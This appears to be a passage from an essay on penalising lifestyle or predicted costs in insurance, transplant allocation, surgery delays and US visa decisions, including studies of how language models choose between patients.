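Even accurate driving data can mislead an insurer if people drive more carefully while they are monitored. Suppose one driver would normally cost his insurer $1,000 a year but drives so carefully during a monitoring trial that the insurer estimates his cost at $600. Another always drives the same way and costs $800. If the first returns to his old habits when the trial ends, the insurer will have given the bigger discount to the more dangerous driver. The insurer can correct for the average improvement during monitoring, but it can't easily tell which drivers improved only temporarily. Permanent monitoring would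 solve this problem but would considerably reduce drivers' privacy.

### Knowing what would lower the price

The smoker can respond to a predicted cost of 6,000 euros only if the insurer tells him which change would lower his premium, by how much and how soon. The insurer also has to make sure that his premium will fall if he makes the change, since a crude model can predict higher costs for quitters than for smokers.

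Insurers may worry that customers who know which data the model uses will manipulate its predictions. Someone who learned that buying a cholesterol-lowering spread raised her price could pay for it in cash. If an upcoming weigh-in lowered her predicted risk, as in Flamholz and colleagues' model, she might book one and change nothing else. Keeping the model secret would prevent some of this, but it would also remove the incentive to change behaviour, because customers wouldn't know which behaviour affects their price.

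Insurers would do better to base the price on a change that lowers the risk and that they can check, such as quitting smoking, which a nicotine test can confirm. They would need good evidence of the effects of quitting, but not a prediction of each person's total cost.

It is hard to find a change the night-shift worker could make to lower her insurance premium. She already eats well, so advice from her insurer to do so would not help. If her premium depends mainly on her working nights, she can lower it only by leaving her job. Someone else will then work those nights, and the model will make the same prediction about them.

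## Losing treatment or admission because of a predicted burden

The night-shift worker could keep her health cover by paying another 3,000 euros. Patients left off a transplant list and families refused a visa usually can't pay extra to change the decision. Mistakes are also harder to correct in these cases. An insurer can refund a customer it overcharged, but a hospital can't reverse a wrong refusal after the patient has died.

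Giving a patient lower priority does the most harm when organs are scarce, but that is also when it is easiest to defend. An insurance pool can spread 3,000 euros over 1,000 members, but a kidney can go to only one patient. Somebody will go without whatever the hospital does, so it needs some reason for choosing. A visa officer doesn't face that kind of choice, because admitting one applicant doesn't usually mean refusing another.

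### Benefit, cause and cost

In an invented example, three patients need the only liver a hospital has this week:

| Patient | Why the liver failed | Years of life a transplant would add | Predicted cost, including surgery (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | Inherited disease | 8 | 150,000 |
| Piotr | Drinking, now stopped | 12 | 200,000 |
| Rosa | Infected blood transfusion | 10 | 120,000 |

A doctor who wanted the liver to add as many years of life as possible would choose Piotr. A doctor who thought people should wait if they caused their own illness would pass over him and then need another reason to choose between Nadia and Rosa. A manager who wanted to keep costs down would choose Rosa.

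If the hospital puts Piotr last because of his "lifestyle", that may be because it expects him to ruin the new liver, blames him for his illness, or wants to save 80,000 euros. These reasons need different evidence. If the hospital expects him to benefit less, it has to forecast how long he would live with and without the transplant. If it blames him, it has to show that drinking destroyed his liver and that he could have stopped. To show that he costs too much, it needs only a forecast of his bills, regardless of his past.

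Public health services usually compare what a treatment costs with the good it does. Norwegian law, for example, sets priorities by expected benefit, cost-effectiveness and severity, as Traina and Feiring (2020) explain in *‘There is no such thing as getting sick justly or unjustly’*. A manager who looked only at predicted costs would see that Piotr's transplant is the most expensive of the three, but not that it costs less than Nadia's for each year of life gained (about 16,700 euros, compared with 18,750).

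Benefit is the most defensible of the three reasons, and software already helps to estimate it. *Beyond generic principles* describes models that predict better than the older scoring systems who will die on a waiting list, who will survive a transplant and which donor suits which patient. But *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* warns that a model built only to maximise survival may give lower priority to patients who have little support after the operation. A man who lives alone may do worse because nobody drives him to his appointments. The hospital could provide transport for much less than the cost of the transplant.

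### Six months without alcohol

For many years, transplant centres required patients with alcohol-related liver disease to stay sober for six months before joining the waiting list. *Alcohol-related liver disease and access to liver transplantation* (Mega, Franchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the centres' two reasons. The liver sometimes recovers once the patient stops drinking, so a transplant might not be needed. Centres also saw six months of sobriety as a sign of commitment.

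Neither reason involves blame, so we can test the rule by whether it directs livers to people who need them and will keep them healthy. It does this badly, because the length of sobriety alone is a poor guide to who will drink again, and some patients can't survive the six-month wait. A 2011 study followed carefully selected patients with severe alcohol-related hepatitis that drugs had failed to help. Six months after an early transplant, 77 per cent were alive, compared with 23 per cent of similar patients who had not had one.

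In a later American study of 147 patients at 12 centres, 94 per cent were alive a year after an early transplant and 84 per cent after three years. The surgical teams chose these patients carefully, so we can't assume that every heavy drinker would do as well.

Defenders of the rule can point to a French and Belgian study in which 34 per cent of patients drank again after an early transplant, compared with 25 per cent after a standard one. But those figures count any drinking, even some wine at a wedding, and sustained harmful drinking was fairly uncommon. If the aim is benefit, the relevant measure is how many patients lose the new liver or die, and patients who have early transplants survive about as well as people who have transplants for other diseases.

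A centre that knows all this and still keeps the rule probably has another reason, most likely the belief that drinkers brought the disease on themselves. That is hard to establish, because only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of heavy drinkers develop cirrhosis, and genes affect which ones. Giving these patients low priority penalises them for bad luck as well as for drinking, which is Cappelen and Norheim's objection to charging people after the outcome. Most patients with the disease also have a moderate or severe alcohol use disorder.

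Hospitals may share some of the responsibility. Mega and colleagues cite a British study of 799 people who died of alcohol-related liver disease. More than half were either diagnosed in the last six months of their lives or never diagnosed. Yet the typical patient had been admitted to hospital five times in the previous five years and had gone to an emergency department four times.

Many centres have dropped the fixed six-month abstinence requirement, though others still insist on a minimum period. Mega and colleagues think stigma harms patients most before they reach the waiting list, when doctors decide whom to refer and assess. A doctor who says "he'll drink the new liver away" is predicting how much the patient would benefit, but may really be blaming him. In one study they cite, assessments of patients' psychological and social circumstances influenced who got onto the list more than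 the severity of their liver failure did.

A formal score at least allows someone to check the prediction later. One score uses four facts about a patient to estimate the risk of sustained drinking after an early liver transplant, but its accuracy is only moderate. Better software could still learn only from people who received a transplant. If centres have always turned away homeless drinkers, there is no record of how well they would have done with one.

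### Surgery after losing weight or giving up cigarettes

Some health services also make smokers and very heavy patients wait for non-urgent operations. Dieteren, Reckers-Droog and colleagues (2021), in *Viewpoints among experts and the public in the Netherlands*, mention a local UK health committee that announced it would postpone such surgery until these patients reached a certain level of health. The committee said it wanted to support people whose health was at risk.

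That is an argument from benefit, and it can be a good one. Traina and Feiring cite evidence that patients who stop smoking before weight-loss surgery have significantly fewer complications. One of the Norwegian doctors they interviewed made a similar point about heavy patients who need a new hip.

Whether a delay helps depends on how many patients change their behaviour. Suppose 12 in every 100 smokers get an infection after a hip replacement, but only 7 in 100 do if they first stop smoking for two months. If a hospital delays surgery for 100 smokers by two months, all of them spend that extra time in pain. The delay prevents five infections if they all stop smoking, but only one if 20 stop. The hospital can prevent more infections with the same delay by giving patients effective help to quit.

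Most of the 80 who are still smoking would come through the operation without an infection, so they would still benefit from it. If the hospital goes on refusing until they quit, it can no longer say that it is waiting for the best moment to operate. A heavy patient who must lose weight first may be in an even worse position, since a bad hip makes it hard to exercise.

A hospital that cares about surgical risk will treat patients with the same risk in the same way. If it delays a smoker's operation because his risk of infection is 12 per cent, it should also delay surgery for someone whose risk is 12 per cent because of a medicine she can stop taking for two months. If it delays only the smoker's operation, it is probably judging him for smoking.

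Germany has made the judgment openly, though for a narrower group. Under a 2007 reform, people can no longer claim free treatment for complications of certain lifestyle choices, such as tattoos and piercings. An infected piercing is usually easy to trace to its cause, unlike most heart attacks.

### A tie between two kidney patients

Kidney patients often have a relative who would give them a kidney but whose blood or tissue doesn't match. In a *kidney exchange*, two or more such patients swap donors. Suppose one patient with blood type A has a donor with type B, and two patients with type B each have a donor with type A. The first patient can swap with either of the other two, but whichever one isn't chosen will be left without a kidney. Software that only tries to arrange as many transplants as possible ranks the two swaps equally.

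In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align With Human Values* (2018), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues proposed letting the public's moral views break such ties, a method they described more fully in a 2020 journal version. They first asked 100 Americans recruited online which facts about patients ought to count. Age came up 80 times. Behaviour affecting health, such as diet and drug use, came up 53 times as something that ought to count and only five times as something that ought not to.

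Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had either no other serious illness or skin cancer in remission, and had drunk either once a month or five times a day before their diagnosis. Everyone judged all 28 possible pairs. From their answers the researchers gave each type of patient a score, so that:

probability of choosing patient A over patient B = A's score ÷ (A's score + B's score)

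A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and one who drank heavily scored 0.103. The formula therefore predicts that people would choose the lighter drinker about 91 per cent of the time (1 ÷ 1.103).

The software first worked out the largest possible number of transplants, and used the scores only to choose among ways of reaching that number. In simulations of five years of matching, it found kidneys for about 62 per cent of patients, the same as without the scores. But it matched young, healthy, light drinkers nearly twice as often as old, heavy drinkers with a history of cancer. Almost all of the difference was among patient-donor pairs with hard-to-match blood types.

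Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order. The heavy-drinking 30-year-old now scored 0.998 instead of 0.103, yet the results hardly changed. A patient who loses a tie gets no kidney, however narrow the margin. So a hospital can't make a lifestyle penalty mild by giving drinking a small weight, at least when that weight is used to choose between otherwise equal patients.

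The survey also didn't establish why people marked drinkers down. Some may have expected drinkers to damage the new kidney, and others may have thought they deserved it less. Nobody can separate these reasons once the answers are turned into a score. Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their scores in a real exchange, where they thought patients, donors and doctors should help set the weights.

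### How language models choose between patients

Hospitals now use *language models*, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help with diagnosis and treatment plans, so researchers have begun to ask them the same questions. John Dickerson, who had worked on the kidney algorithm, gave its 28 choices to language models from 2024 and 2025 with Hosseini and other colleagues (*Who Gets the Kidney?*, 2025). They ran each model 30 times and compared the results with the 289 people's answers.

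People generally gave more weight to age than to drinking, but many models gave more weight to drinking. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the patient who rarely drank, even if that patient was a 70-year-old who had had cancer and the other was an otherwise healthy 30-year-old. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, however much he drank.

The models' choices were also much more uniform than people's. In a separate set of 14 choices, which eight of the models answered 60 times each, people went against the majority view 17 per cent of the time, compared with between 0.2 and 6 per cent for the models. The models also rarely took the option of tossing a coin. A heavy drinker will sometimes be favoured when several doctors choose between patients, but he may lose every time if every hospital uses the same model.

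Dickerson and colleagues made models agree with people more often by training them on human decisions. After 3,960 examples, the best of four smaller models predicted people's choices correctly 77 per cent of the time, up from 58. But the training also made the models favour lighter drinkers more strongly, because people did. Bringing a model closer to public opinion can therefore make it harsher, which is an improvement only if the public is right.

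*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that language models largely agreed with people that patients were morally responsible for harmful behaviour, but this hardly ever affected whom the models chose to receive a scarce treatment. People's judgments of responsibility did affect their choices. The study treats this as a gap between models and humans, but the models' position is coherent under Scanlon's distinction, since a patient's drinking can be attributable to him without giving anyone a reason to deny him a liver. The results may differ from those of the kidney study because of the models or the wording of the questions. Either way, a hospital couldn't assume that the next model it bought would treat drinkers as the last one did.

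Telling a model to ignore irrelevant facts may not work. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) made a version of GPT-5 choose 30,618 times which of two patients should receive something such as an early specialist appointment. They told it that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. A patient with a high-status job still had only a 30.5 per cent chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical service worker, and an Indigenous patient had an 80.7 per cent chance of being chosen over a white one. The model also picked the patient listed first 76.6 per cent of the time. It couldn't declare a tie, which probably exaggerated the effects, and the experiment didn't include smoking or drinking. But a hospital that told a model to disregard lifestyle would have to test whether it did.

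### Projected cost at the border

The clearest recent case of refusing people because of what they may cost comes from US visa policy and doesn't involve AI. On 6 November 2025 the State Department sent its embassies and consulates a cable about *public charges*. Officials can refuse visas to these people, whom the government has long defined, roughly, as those likely to depend mainly on it for support, through cash benefits or long-term institutional care.

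According to KFF Health News' *Immigrants With Health Conditions May Be Denied Visas*, the department told officers to consider conditions including heart disease, cancer, diabetes and mental illness, which "can require hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of care". It encouraged them to consider obesity too, because it can lead to asthma, sleep apnoea and high blood pressure. Officers must consider whether applicants could pay for their care over their "entire expected lifespan" without those forms of public support. They must also consider whether a dependant's disability or illness would stop the applicant from working.

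How an applicant became ill does not affect the decision. Someone born with a heart defect is assessed in the same way as someone who smoked for 30 years, and a rich smoker has a better chance than a poor person who never smoked. The off-piste skier would probably have no trouble, since he is healthy when he applies. By luck egalitarian standards this is a very poor test, because it penalises bad luck and can overlook risks people choose to take.

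The government's reason is the cost to taxpayers. In Axios' *State Department says visas can be denied over diabetes, obesity*, a department spokesperson says the immigration system should not burden taxpayers, and a White House spokesperson points out that officials have been able to refuse people on financial grounds for 100 years. A state does owe its own members things it doesn't owe everyone who wants to join them. But the officer has to predict both whether an applicant will need expensive care and whether they will be able to pay for it. Suppose that of 100 applicants with diabetes, 30 will one day need very expensive care, and six of those will be unable to pay and will depend on the government. An officer who refuses all 100 turns away 94 people who would never have done so.

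The list of conditions is also broad. KFF's *New Trump Administration Health-Related Visa Guidance Could Impact Millions of Noncitizens* (2025) estimates that 47 per cent of noncitizen adults in the United States have had at least one of them, compared with 66 per cent of citizens.

Charles Wheeler, a lawyer at the Catholic Legal Immigration Network, objects that visa officers have no medical training and shouldn't make such projections based on their own knowledge or bias. He also told KFF Health News that the cable seems to conflict with the department's own manual, under which officers can't refuse someone because of "what if" scenarios. Software would have more medical information than the officers, but it couldn't make the projections the department asks for either. Delphi-2M's forecasts were hardly better after 20 years than guesses based on age and sex, and a 25-year-old applicant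 may live for another 60. Healthier applicants may even have higher lifetime costs, since slim non-smokers had the highest in the Dutch estimates.

Wheeler's organisation and several people facing exclusion sued on 2 February 2026, in *Catholic Legal Immigration Network v. Rubio*. They are also challenging a ban on visas for nationals of 75 countries. They argue that the cable is discriminatory, and that the policies violate the law on how agencies make decisions and the constitutional rights to due process and equal protection. As of July 2026, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project listed no ruling.

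Other countries also turn people away over medical costs, but some of them publish a limit:

| Country | Limit over five years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, from July 2024 | A$86,000 | A$17,200 |
| Canada, 2025 | C$135,810 | C$27,162 |
| New Zealand, from 2022 | NZ$81,000 | NZ$16,200 |

Care that costs 6,000 a year in local money would cost 30,000 over five years, well below all three limits. Over 40 years it would cost 240,000, which a US officer might well count as "hundreds of thousands". The length of the period therefore matters as much as the illness. Five years is also short enough for a doctor to estimate treatment and prices sensibly.

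A published limit, such as Australia's A$86,000, lets applicants check and dispute a refusal, but it doesn't make the refusal fair to a child who didn't choose to have a costly inherited disease. Canada exempts refugees and the sponsored spouses and children of its residents from its limit, recognising that some people have a claim to enter whatever they cost. Australia generally disregards whether applicants could pay privately, which avoids disadvantaging the poor but also excludes some people who would have cost the public nothing.

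### What doctors and the public accept

Traina and Feiring interviewed 15 Norwegian doctors who treated obesity, infections or transplant patients. All of them thought people should look after their health, but they were reluctant to make responsibility a formal test for treatment. They mostly accepted considering it where behaviour affected how well treatment worked, as when a drug works only if the patient takes it every day. Few thought patients deserved lower priority for their behaviour. They doubted that people could always avoid bad habits or that anyone could prove what had caused an illness, and they worried about harshness, prying and making inequality worse.

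Two of the doctors gave a reason unrelated to the patient. They said fewer families might agree to donate if the public heard that livers were going to people who kept drinking. They may be right, and people would die if donations fell. But this argument makes a patient's place on the list depend on public prejudice. If families objected to donating to prisoners or foreigners, it would justify putting those patients at the bottom of the list too.

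Dieteren and colleagues asked 37 experts and 44 members of the Dutch public to rank 34 statements about how to set priorities in health care, and found four broad viewpoints. Only one included support for taking responsibility for lifestyle into account, and it was based on the answers of 11 people, eight of them from the public. Even in that viewpoint, the statement that people who live healthily should come before people who don't scored only 0 on a scale from −4 to +4, while the importance of preventing illness scored +4. The sample was small and 15 of the experts were students, so the study can't show how common each view is.

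Larger surveys give higher figures for some questions. Dieteren and colleagues cite one in which half of the Dutch public would support using smoking to set priorities, and Traina and Feiring cite one in which a third of Norwegians would support higher charges for self-inflicted illness. People seem more willing to support such a rule in general than to apply it to a particular person. One of the Norwegian doctors described feeling exasperated when reading a patient's file and then meeting the person it was about.

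No such meeting takes place when software decides, which may be part of why people distrust it. *Americans Reject Use of AI for Medical and Coverage Decisions* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI helping their doctor to make a diagnosis or plan treatment. Only 5 per cent were open to AI deciding insurance claims without human review, and almost half wanted AI to play no part in those decisions. Pew didn't ask about lifestyle penalties, but people trusted doctors to use AI in their interests more than they trusted insurers, governments or hospital managers, who have the most to gain from predicting what a patient will cost.
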